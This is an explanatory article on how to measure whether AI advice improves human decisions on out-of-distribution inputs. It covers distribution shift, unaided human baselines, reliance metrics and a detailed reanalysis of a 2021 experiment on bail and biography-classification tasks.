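# Does AI assistance improve human performance on out-of-distribution examples? How to measure it, and why people working unaided must be measured too

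## What is an out-of-distribution example, and what would it mean for AI to help with one?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) example is an input to a machine learning model that comes from a different population than the model's training data. Models tend to make more mistakes on such inputs. In medicine, criminal justice and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, a person usually makes the final decision, partly because people are expected to notice when the model is wrong. Since about 2021, researchers in human-AI interaction have run experiments to test whether they do. The experiments compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model's help, both on inputs that resemble the training data and on inputs that do not.

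### Training data, test data and the random split

Suppose a court wants to predict whether a defendant, if released before trial, will be rearrested or fail to appear. A developer collects records of past defendants. Each record lists features, such as age, number of prior arrests and type of offence, and what happened after the defendant's release. An algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the features as accurately as possible. That rule is the model, and the records are its training data. To test the model, the developer runs it on other records, the test data, and counts the correct predictions.

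Developers normally split one set of records at random into a training set and a test set, so both have the same mix of ages, offences and neighbourhoods, apart from chance differences. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when P(X, Y), the joint probability of features X and outcomes Y, is the same in training and testing. An in-distribution example is then a test input drawn from that shared population. Any difference between the two probabilities is a distribution shift, and it makes the test data OOD. While the probabilities match, a model's error rate on a large sample is close to its error rate in the whole population, so a good test score is a fair forecast of performance in use. When they differ, the score reflects performance on a different population of defendants from the one the model will be used on.

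A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes an expensive mistake by a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, and testing it on a randomly held-out portion of the same samples would have confirmed the result. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease, and sick and healthy patients taking the test in practice would not have differed in those ways.

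*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) argued that experiments on AI-assisted decisions also relied on random splits, and so studied the best case for the AI. It proposed splitting the records by a feature such as age instead. For example, a 19-year-old defendant would be out-of-distribution for a model trained only on defendants aged 25 or over.

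### What can go wrong with the 19-year-old

A simple model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Its weight for age comes from comparing 30-year-olds with 50-year-olds, and for a 19-year-old it extends the same line beyond the ages in the training data. Its weight for a clean record has a similar problem, because a clean adult record covers 27 years for a 45-year-old, seven for the youngest person in the training data, and only one for the 19-year-old. Calling the 19-year-old's case OOD means that the training data offer little support for the model's answer, though the answer may still be right.

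So far only the inputs have changed, which is usually called covariate shift. The mix of features is new, but the relation between features and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of dogs, where the correct label is still "dog". Developers can sometimes correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the training records that are common in the new population and rare in the old one. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that this requires every kind of case in the new population to have had some chance of appearing in the training data. Here, 19-year-olds had no chance of appearing, so there are no records of them to give more weight to.

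The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that the same file predicts a different outcome today than it would have in 2000. This is called concept shift, and criminal justice has a well-documented case of it. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,057 people from Chicago. The researchers trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. For the older group, predicted and actual arrest rates matched almost exactly. For the younger group, one standard model overpredicted arrest by about 89%, so that a predicted risk of 40% corresponded to an actual rate of roughly 21%. The researchers counted arrests over the same ages in both groups, but society had changed in between,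 and the old risk factors no longer carried the same risk.

Geography can have a similar effect. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that informs bail decisions in the United States, draws on 1.5 million cases from across the country. Even with that much data, it "fails catastrophically in some areas" because crime patterns there differ from the national average, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024).

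A third kind of failure occurs when the right answer is a category that was missing from the training data. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats and then shown a fox, which it can only mislabel. This can't happen to the bail model, because every defendant either breaks the terms of release or doesn't, but a model that sorts biographies into five professions would have no correct label for a plumber's.

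The technical literature is inconsistent in how it names these shifts. Tamang and colleagues classify unseen categories as concept shift, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* classifies them as shifts in the features, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies them as "label shift", a term others reserve for a change in how common each outcome is. For an experiment with people, the consequences of a shift matter more than its name. The model will sometimes be right about drawings of dogs, so a person who always overrules it will reject some correct answers, whereas overruling it on the fox is always correct. Two studies can therefore both report results "on OOD examples" after giving their participants quite different problems.

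### Unfamiliar to the model, ordinary to a person

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a particular model. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) makes this depend on the whole training setup, including the model's architecture, because two models trained on the same data can handle the same new input differently.

In image recognition, a test set can quickly stop being OOD as training data changes. For years researchers tested robustness with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. These images were OOD for models trained on ImageNet, a large curated collection of clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that they are no longer OOD for models trained on images gathered from the web, which include many blurry and noisy pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C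 therefore no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar images.

People's experience rarely matches the model's. A court officer who has dealt with hundreds of teenagers will find nothing strange about a 19-year-old. The clearest early evidence also comes from images. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to label ImageNet photographs, then tested them on the original images and on a newer set, ImageNetV2. The people were equally accurate on both, while every model did worse on the newer set. On the object categories, people's lead over the best model grew from 4% to 10%. An earlier paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found much the same with a smaller image collection, where the new pictures that were hardest for the models were not especially hard for people.

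That was the situation around 2020, but it has since changed. Li and colleagues built six strange new distortions, including one that reassembles a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested them on 19 people in a laboratory and a large set of models. The best models matched or beat the best human observers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who had two and a half seconds per image and faced distortions that the researchers had picked partly because people find them difficult. Still, we can no longer assume that people generally cope better than models with material the models were not trained on.

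A second reason for caution applies more to the 19-year-old than to any picture. A person who looks at a drawing of a dog knows the answer, but nobody who reads a defendant's file knows whether the defendant will turn up in court in three months. Liu and colleagues separate tasks in which human judgement defines the right answer from tasks in which an outside event, often a future one, settles it. In the second kind, people can judge a case badly even when it feels entirely familiar. Their experience may also be out of date in the same way as the model's. A judge who formed a sense of risk from people born in the early 1980s could well make the error that Montana and colleagues found in their models.

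### Deciding with a model's help

In the arrangement usually studied, a model recommends an answer, and a person sees the recommendation along with the case and makes the final decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a judge who receives an estimate of a defendant's risk and then decides on bail.

Often the screen also shows an explanation, which is any information about why the model gave its answer. The most common kind highlights the words or features that pushed the prediction one way or the other. Other systems show similar cases from the training data or give a reason in prose. Some explanations are interactive, such as Liu and colleagues' interface, where participants could move a slider to make the defendant older and see whether the prediction changed. A confidence score is not an explanation, because it shows the model's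 confidence in its answer but not the reason for it. To measure what an explanation adds, experimenters compare it with a prediction-only condition, in which participants see the model's answer without an explanation.

A highlight in these displays can show that the defendant's age raised the predicted risk, but it does not show whether the training data included anyone of that age.

Three accuracy figures describe how well the arrangement works, all measured on the same items:

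- H, the unaided baseline, is the accuracy of comparable people who do the items without AI.
- A is the accuracy of the model's own answers.
- T is the accuracy of people's final answers when they have the model's help.

The benefit of assistance is T − H, which is positive when people do better with the model than without it. The gap to the AI is T − A, which compares assisted people with the model alone. When T is higher than both H and A, the result is complementary performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "synergy" and uses "human augmentation" for the weaker result that T is higher than H. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) also writes T > H and T > A as separate conditions.

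Two results that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show why the conditions need to be separated. Both come from experiments with the same design, interface and pool of participants. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the model 73%, and people with the model 69%. Assistance raised people's score by 14 points, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the model again 73%, and the two together 90%, which is complementary performance.

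Which goal matters depends on the alternative. If the law requires a human decision, the hotel result is good news, because the realistic alternative to 69% is the 55% people score without the AI. If the operator is free to automate, the same result is a reason to automate the decision.

### Catching the model's errors, or following them

Assisted people can over-rely on the model by accepting its answer when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. Liu and colleagues call these overtrust and undertrust. In a yes-or-no task such as the bail prediction, the gap between assisted people and the AI, T − A, equals the share of items on which people overturn a wrong answer minus the share on which they overturn a right one. With more than two options, this equation may not hold, because a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another.

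For each item, Campagner and colleagues classify the person's own judgement, the model's answer and the final decision as right or wrong. The benefit of assistance, T − H, is then the share of items on which a wrong judgement became a right decision, minus the share on which a right judgement became a wrong decision.

The hope is that human oversight helps more on OOD inputs, because the model makes more errors there for people to catch, and because a person may know something that the training data left out. Psychologists call an extreme version of this a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when anyone can see that he has just broken his leg. Liu and colleagues began their study expecting a milder version, in which people would be better at spotting a model's faulty patterns on defendants unlike those in its training data.

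For this to work, the person has to be right where the model is wrong, and also has to recognise which cases those are. The second requirement is more worrying, because a prediction about a 19-year-old appears on the same screen and in the same format as one about a 40-year-old, and a person used to good advice may keep taking it. Campagner and colleagues report a related pattern from seven clinical case studies, which they call a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting a model that is much stronger than they are.

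To illustrate the harm such a habit could do, suppose that unaided people are right about 65 of every 100 defendants, whatever the defendants' age, while the model is right about 70 of every 100 older defendants and 60 of every 100 younger ones. If people correct 20 of the model's 40 errors on the younger group but also overturn 10 of its correct answers, they reach 70% accuracy on that group, which is better than either the model or unaided people. If they accept every answer, they match the model's accuracy, which is five percentage points better than they would have done alone on older defendants and five points worse on younger ones.

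## What does each comparison show, and what is lost without people working alone?

A model's recommendation usually changes a person's answer only when it differs from what they would have answered alone, and even then most people switch only some of the time. So the effect of assistance depends on how often the person and the model disagree, which of them is right when they do, and how often the person switches.

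### How switching turns H and A into T

In a task with two possible answers, such as the bail prediction, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. Switching to the model's answer corrects an error if the model is right and creates one if the person was. The benefit of assistance is therefore

T − H = s₊ × P(person alone wrong, AI right) − s₋ × P(person alone right, AI wrong)

where s₊ is the switch rate on items where the model is right and the person would have been wrong, and s₋ is the switch rate on items where the person would have been right and the model is wrong.

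This assumes that people change their answers only when they disagree with the model, and only to the model's answer. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) similarly assumes that a recommendation can move a decision toward the recommended action but never away from it. The assumption fails if someone distrusts the model so much that they drop an answer because the model shares it. Questions can have more than two options as long as people choose between their own answer and the model's, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy.

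Now suppose people switch equally often whether the model is right or wrong, so that both rates equal s. Items that both sides get right count equally toward A and H, so the difference between the two probabilities in the formula is just A − H, and

T − H = s(A − H)

T is then a weighted average of H and A, so it must lie between them. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise point out that simple averages can never produce synergy. Assisted people can beat both the model and unaided people only if s₊ is higher than s₋, meaning that they adopt the model's answer more readily when it is right than when it is wrong.

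A single switch rate of 0.78 would account for the whole 14-point gain on hotel reviews in the previous section, even if people could not tell good advice from bad. In the bird results from the same section, assisted people beat both the model and unaided people. No single switch rate can produce that, so those participants must have been choosing when to switch.

### The same habit on two kinds of input

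Suppose people working alone are right on 70% of both in-distribution and OOD items, while the model is right on 85% of in-distribution items and 60% of OOD items. Suppose also that when people disagree with the model, they switch to its answer 60% of the time, regardless of who is right.

| | H | A | T | Benefit of assistance (T − H) | Gap to the AI (T − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 70% | 85% | 79% | +9 points | −6 points |
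| OOD | 70% | 60% | 64% | −6 points | +4 points |

Researchers who measured only A and T would not find out that the model made people worse on unfamiliar inputs, where they would have scored 70% without it. They would see that people with the model's help scored six points below the model alone on familiar inputs and four points above it on unfamiliar ones. They would probably report that human oversight works where it is most needed.

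The participants in this example treat the model the same way throughout. With a single switch rate, the gap to the AI equals (1 − s)(H − A) and the benefit of assistance equals s(A − H). When the model gets worse relative to people, the gap therefore improves and the benefit shrinks. The two measures must move in opposite directions as long as people sometimes switch and sometimes don't. So an improved gap to the AI on OOD inputs is not by itself evidence that people have become better at catching errors.

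How selective people must be for the model to do no harm depends on how much their errors overlap with the model's. If the errors are independent, the model is right and the person wrong on 18% of OOD items, and the person is right and the model wrong on 28%. If people accept 60% of the model's corrections (s₊ = 0.6), they gain 10.8 points, so the share of its errors they accept (s₋) has to fall to about 39% for them to break even.

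On in-distribution items, people can easily avoid being harmed by assistance, but beating the model is very hard. With s₊ at 0.6, they lose 10.2 points relative to the model by not taking up its correct answers. They can gain at most 10.5 points by resisting model errors that they would have avoided on their own, so they would have to resist about 97% of those errors to beat the model's 85%.

Combining in-distribution and OOD items in one score can hide the harm completely. If a tenth of a study's items are OOD, people would score 77.5% overall with assistance and 70% without it, which looks like a solid benefit.

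To find out whether the shift in inputs changes what assistance does, researchers can use a difference in differences:

(T − H on OOD inputs) − (T − H on in-distribution inputs)

In the example this is −6 − 9, or −15 points. The calculation needs an unaided baseline for each kind of input because the new items may be easier or harder for people. Suppose the OOD items were easier and unaided people scored 80% on them. At the same switch rate, assisted people would score 68%, which is 11 points below their score on familiar inputs. But the benefit of assistance would have dropped by 21 points, from +9 to −12, so comparing assisted scores alone would miss almost half of the change.

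Assistance harms performance on OOD inputs if T − H is negative on those inputs. A negative difference in differences shows only that the benefit is lower on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones. If the benefit fell from +9 to +2, the difference would be −7, but the model would still be useful on OOD inputs.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of reliance

A common way to measure over-reliance is to count how often assisted people give the model's answer when it is wrong, but people make some of the same mistakes without help. In a two-choice task, if a person and the model both get an item wrong, they have given the same answer, even if the person never saw the model's.

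In the worked example with independent errors, people agree with 30% of the model's wrong answers when unaided and 72% when assisted, so the model's advice accounts for 42 points. If people instead find the model's OOD errors harder than other items, they might get half of them wrong alone. At the same switch rate, the model would then mislead people on 30% of its errors, but assisted people would agree with 80% of its wrong answers. Without the unaided figure, the rise from 72% to 80% would look like worse over-reliance.

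Overall agreement can mislead in the other direction. With independent errors, it falls from about 86% on in-distribution items to 82% on OOD items. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for growing caution, even though the switch rate stays at 0.6.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to agreement measures on these grounds. They also argue that it matters ethically whether the model's advice caused a person's mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

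Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in a random subset of bail hearings. The recommendation was either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Without the second figure, a reader could mistake agreement that would have occurred anyway for deference to the tool. If seeing the recommendation never moved the judge away from it, the judge switched in roughly 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

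### Formal measures of reliance and the data they need

Schemmer and colleagues measure switching directly. Each participant answers an item alone, sees the model's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the fraction of the time people adopt the model's answer when their first answer was wrong and the model's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the fraction of the time they keep their first answer when it was right and the model's was wrong. These are s₊ and 1 − s₋ in the notation above.

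Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people judging whether hotel reviews were fake, with the items picked so that the model was right half the time. In the prediction-only condition, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, so people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. With rates this close, they seem to have been reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. The single-rate formula, with s at 0.29, predicts that assistance would lower accuracy by 1.6 points, and accuracy did fall by that much, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

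Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance means much without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The uncertainty around both effects was large, but their directions suggest that examples made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right.

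In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead object that judging reliance by outcomes is unfair to the person. If a model is usually right and the person has no better information, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They define reliance as the overall switch rate, the chance that someone takes the model's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one.

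This gives a scale that runs from the better of H and A, which anyone could reach by always following the person or always following the AI, up to the ideal decision-maker's score. Guo and colleagues split the amount by which people fall short of the ideal score into *reliance loss*, which comes from switching too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching on the wrong items. To separate the two losses, they calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to switch exactly as often as the participants did.

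In the OOD row of the worked example, if errors are independent and we assume for simplicity that an ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right, that decision-maker would score 88%, missing only the items that both the person and the AI get wrong. It would switch to the AI's answer on 39% of disagreements. If it had to switch on 60%, as the participants did, it would score about 78%. The participants scored 64%, so about 10 points of their 24-point shortfall come from switching too often and 14 from switching on the wrong items. On the in-distribution items the ideal switch rate is 71%, so switching on 60% of disagreements is under-reliance there and over-reliance on the OOD items.

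The split affects what one would try to fix. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because they made people rely too much on the model. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the model more than they should have, but this accounted for little of the loss. Most of it came from people choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the model's answers, so advising them to trust the model less in general would have recovered very little.

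The method needs each person's own answer on each item and an estimate of how likely each side is to be right given everything on the screen. When every item is a different piece of text, the estimate can easily fit noise, so Guo and colleagues describe how to compute an upper and a lower bound for the ideal score.

Asking people for their own answer first can also change how they use the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest and found that people who made their own prediction before seeing the model's had a more appropriate overall level of reliance on it, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Using a separate unaided group avoids this problem. If unaided people are right on 70% of the items that the model gets wrong, and assisted people are right on 28% of them, then the model's advice changed 42 of every 70 right answers to wrong ones,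 and s₋ is 0.6. The same calculation on the items that the model gets right gives s₊. Both are group averages, and they assume that advice only moves people towards the model's answer, never away from it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, don't use unaided answers. They note that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before seeing the model's answer. In a two-choice task, their method needs only the model's accuracy, the final accuracy and the share of items on which people follow the model. From these they calculate how often people followed right answers, followed wrong ones, rejected right ones and rejected wrong ones. They applied the method to Liu and colleagues' in-distribution results on one dataset. Participants who saw non-interactive explanations rejected a wrong answer on 4.1% of items and a right one on 10.0%,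 so their interventions made accuracy lower than the model's own.

Schoeffer and colleagues also score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best accuracy people could have reached while following the model as often as they did. In the worked example with independent errors, this score rises from 0.29 on in-distribution items to 0.61 on OOD items, even though the benefit of assistance falls from +9 to −6 and people's switching behavior stays the same. The score rises because people's own knowledge leads them to agree with right answers more than with wrong ones, which the score treats as skill in handling advice. The same work defines complementarity as final decisions that are better than the model's alone, so the OOD group would count as a success by that definition too.

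Even T > A can be due to chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a model is right on seven items out of ten, and a person follows it on seven of the ten, chosen at random, the person has an 18% chance of getting more items right than the model. Such chance results are especially likely in small experiments.

### What researchers can still recover when a comparison is missing

Suppose nobody in a finished study worked unaided. If advice only moves people toward the model's answer, we can still infer some of the answers they would have given alone. People who rejected the model's answer would have given the same final answer without it, so they would have been right alone only when the model was wrong. When the final answer matches the model's, we cannot tell whether the person would have been right alone.

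Assistance can therefore lower accuracy by at most the share of items on which people followed a wrong answer, and raise it by at most the share on which they followed a right one. For the OOD items in the worked example, T − H could be anything from −29 to +53 points. Schoeffer and colleagues' figures for Liu and colleagues' participants give a range of −28.5 to +57.4 points. The range is as wide as the share of items on which people followed the model, so the data are least informative where over-reliance is the greatest concern.

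A missing figure for AI alone is much less of a problem in a laboratory, because the researchers know the right answers and can run the model on the items afterwards without recruiting anyone.

This is harder to measure in court because, when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still gives an estimate of T − H, though not of T or H separately. On average, the hearings with and without the recommendation involve equal shares of people who would have behaved well. If the judge releases a larger share of those people without cash bail when shown the recommendation, which researchers can observe, the share given cash bail needlessly must fall by the same amount.

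The error rate of the tool alone could be estimated only as a range, because nobody had put its recommendations into effect automatically, but the ranges were narrow enough to be useful. The judge's error rate was essentially the same with and without the recommendation. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

Updating a model after a trial leaves another kind of gap. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use the old trial to put limits on the new model's effect. They assume that correct predictions do no harm compared with wrong ones, and that users trust a model more where it performs better, so its correct predictions help more and its errors hurt more. If both models make the same correct prediction for a patient, and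 the new model performs better on such patients, the patient's outcome should be at least as good as it was under the old model. The method can also use the trial's unaided group, under the optional assumption that when the new model defers to the doctor, the doctor acts as if there were no model.

Trial data can contradict these assumptions but can't prove them. The demonstration so far is a simulation. The assumption about trust is especially doubtful on OOD inputs. Doctors can learn where a model does badly only after seeing it fail there, so they may trust it on a new kind of patient as much as they did on the old kind.

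### Which comparison serves which decision

As the hotel result showed, the relevant comparison is T − H when a person must make the decision, and T − A when the operator could automate it. An operator who can choose among people alone, the model alone and the two together needs to know H, A and T.

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from a whole literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

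Even A may be the wrong figure for deciding whether to automate, because the advice that helps people most need not come from the system that would decide best alone. McLaughlin and Spiess gave people 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each and varied the algorithm that advised them. The most helpful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure, and people using it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. The fair comparison for automation is therefore the best rule that could run without a person, which may differ from the rule that produced the advice participants saw.

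In the worked example, assistance is never the best choice. The model alone does best on in-distribution inputs, and people alone do best on OOD inputs. If the operator can't tell the two apart in advance, the model alone is best when fewer than 60% of inputs are OOD, and people alone are best above that. Assistance is at most a hedge for an operator who doesn't know what mix to expect. A court that must leave the decision to a judge could instead show the recommendation for older defendants and withhold it for the 19-year-old. To justify that, it would need to know how well judges decide cases like the 19-year-old's without a recommendation.

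## What happened when people were tested on both kinds of input?

Liu and colleagues were the first to include distribution shift in an experiment on AI-assisted decisions. They expected assisted people to do worse than the model on in-distribution items, as in most earlier studies, and to match or outperform it on out-of-distribution items. The gap shrank on out-of-distribution items, but no group outperformed the model by more than chance could explain. One group worked without any AI, which makes it possible to examine whether the model's help made people more accurate, a question the researchers gave less attention.

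### Three tasks, each split by one feature

In the first task, called ICPSR after the archive that holds the data, participants predict whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss a court date. The records cover 40,551 people arrested in the United States between 1990 and 2009, with seven features each: gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, prior failures to appear and type of offence. In the second, COMPAS, participants predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It uses 7,214 defendants from a dataset that became well known through a ProPublica article on bias in risk scores. In the third, BIOS, participants read a short biography from the web and decide whether its subject is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues picked these five out of 29 professions because a classifier confused them with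 one another most.

To create OOD items, the researchers sorted each dataset by one feature into ten bins of equal size, tried training on different sets of bins, and kept the split that gave the largest drop in the model's accuracy. They trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore OOD. The researchers also tried splitting by gender, but accuracy differed by only about one point in ICPSR and three in BIOS.

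Length poses a different problem for a model than age does. A short biography contains much the same words as a long one but fewer of them, so the model has less information to use.

All three models were linear, like the simple weighted model in the 19-year-old's case. The researchers balanced the outcomes among the test items so that guessing would score 50% on the recidivism tasks and 20% on BIOS. If the training records kept their natural mix of outcomes, even the "in-distribution" test items were not strictly in-distribution, because their outcomes occurred in different proportions.

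### Six groups, three of them without AI on the screen

Each task had 1,296 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 216 in each of six conditions. Participants worked through a few practice items, learning the true answer after each one, and then answered ten in-distribution and ten OOD test items, drawn at random from a pool of 180 of each kind. Each condition is named for the type of explanation given during practice, followed by the type given during the test.

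| Condition | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None/None (human-only) | 2 items, no AI | No AI |
| Static/None | 5 or 6 items with predictions and highlights | No AI |
| Interactive/None | 5 or 6 items with predictions and interactive explanations | No AI |
| Static/Static | As Static/None | Predictions and highlights |
| Interactive/Static | As Interactive/None | Predictions and highlights |
| Interactive/Interactive | As Interactive/None | Predictions and interactive explanations |

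The highlights marked features or words in colour. In the interactive version, participants could also change a defendant's features or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changed. Neither version showed participants how similar an item was to the training data, but participants in a concurrent experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin knew about the shift.

Liu and colleagues call all six groups "human-AI teams" and report an "accuracy gain" for each, which is the group's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same items. For the human-only group, this is H − A. For the two groups that practised with the AI and then worked without it, it is close to H − A. It is T − A only for the other three groups.

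### People alone against the model alone

The human-only group and the model scored as follows on the items that the group saw.

| Items | Task | AI alone (A) | People alone (H) | AI's lead (A − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | ICPSR | 68.4% | 60.9% | +7.5 points |
| In-distribution | COMPAS | 65.5% | 60.0% | +5.5 points |
| In-distribution | BIOS | 84.1% | 63.5% | +20.6 points |
| OOD | ICPSR | 55.0% | 55.9% | −0.9 points |
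| OOD | COMPAS | 56.1% | 54.5% | +1.6 points |
| OOD | BIOS | 76.6% | 68.4% | +8.2 points |

In the recidivism tasks, the model did much worse on young defendants, and people did about five points worse. Both ended up not far above chance. In BIOS, the model lost 7.5 points on short biographies, while people gained almost five.

The last column shows a limit on what the experiment could find. Assistance can do serious harm only if the model is clearly worse than the people it advises, and it was not clearly worse in any of the three tasks. People outperformed the model only on young ICPSR defendants, by less than a point. If people switched at a single rate, assistance could have lowered their performance by at most 0.9 points. These results therefore cannot reassure a court whose model performs well below its judges on some group of defendants.

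### The gap shrank for people who had no AI

On in-distribution items, all six groups did significantly worse than the model in all three tasks. On OOD items, all six still did significantly worse in BIOS, but they did about as well as the model in the recidivism tasks, ICPSR and COMPAS. Four groups scored slightly above the model in ICPSR and one did in COMPAS, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and AI did not achieve complementary performance, and that the performance gap with the AI is smaller on OOD items.

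Both conclusions are sound, but it is easy to read too much into the second. Two of the four ICPSR groups with a positive score had no AI during the test, and one of them, Interactive/None, had the highest score of all. In COMPAS, the only group with a positive score was also Interactive/None, so no group that could see the model's predictions scored above the model, even by chance.

The table above shows the same pattern. Among people who never saw a prediction, the difference from the model improved by 8.4 points in ICPSR, 3.9 in COMPAS and 12.4 in BIOS. We would expect a smaller gap among assisted people if they behaved as before while the model got worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and examine people's agreement with the model for signs of a change in behaviour.

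Their account of COMPAS is inconsistent on this point. The main text reports the shrinkage as significant at p < 0.001 in all six conditions, but the caption to the appendix figure makes an exception for the human-only group. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (2024), includes the study and repeats both statements. The caption is probably right. The human-only group's change of 3.9 points is based on 2,160 answers for each kind of input, so it is roughly two to three standard errors, depending on how often people and the model disagreed. Significance at p < 0.001 requires about 3.3, and more after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. The discrepancy does not affect the assisted groups, but it weakens the evidence that the gap between people alone and the model shrank at all in COMPAS.

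Assisted people beat unaided people in the BIOS task, but no group reliably beat the AI in any task. Later writers have sometimes overstated these results. Vaccaro and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment among studies in which combining people with AI led to "better outcomes than humans or AI working alone".

### Did the AI make people more accurate?

Liu and colleagues devote less of their paper to the benefit of assistance, T − H, but they did test for it by comparing accuracy across the six conditions, separately for each kind of input.

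In ICPSR and COMPAS, no condition differed significantly from any other on either kind of input. People did no better when they saw the model's predictions, even on in-distribution defendants, where the model outperformed them by 5.5 to 7.5 points.

On in-distribution biographies in BIOS, all three groups with AI on the screen outperformed all three groups without it. The same was true on short, out-of-distribution biographies, except that the Interactive/Static group no longer did significantly better than the human-only group. Extra practice can't explain the benefit of assistance, because the assisted groups also outperformed people who had practised with the same explanations and then worked alone.

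"No significant difference" in the recidivism tasks does not mean no difference. With 2,160 answers per group on each kind of input, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is about three points either way, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose people switched to the model's answer on half of their disagreements with it, whether it was right or wrong. The formula from the previous section, T − H = s(A − H), then gives these benefits:

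| Task | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | +3.8 points | −0.5 points |
| COMPAS | +2.8 points | +0.8 points |
| BIOS | +10.3 points | +4.1 points |

This calculation uses the published averages and a rate of one half chosen only for illustration, and the researchers do not report it themselves. But it fits their findings that the benefit is large in BIOS, smaller on short biographies, and hard to detect in the recidivism tasks. This pattern could arise even if people did not know when the model was right.

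A reanalysis allows a more direct estimate of how much assistance helped. Schoeffer and colleagues' figures, discussed in the previous section, imply that people who saw static explanations were right on 61.5% of in-distribution items in one of the two recidivism datasets. Unaided people scored 60.9% in ICPSR and 60.0% in COMPAS, so assistance raised accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points, whichever dataset the 61.5% comes from.

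BIOS is also a real example of the two measures moving in opposite directions. The gap to the AI improved significantly on short biographies, the OOD items, in every condition. But the human-only group scored 4.9 points higher on short biographies than on long ones, while the assisted groups' scores did not differ significantly between the two. If the assisted groups did equally well on both lengths, the benefit of assistance was about five points smaller on the short biographies.

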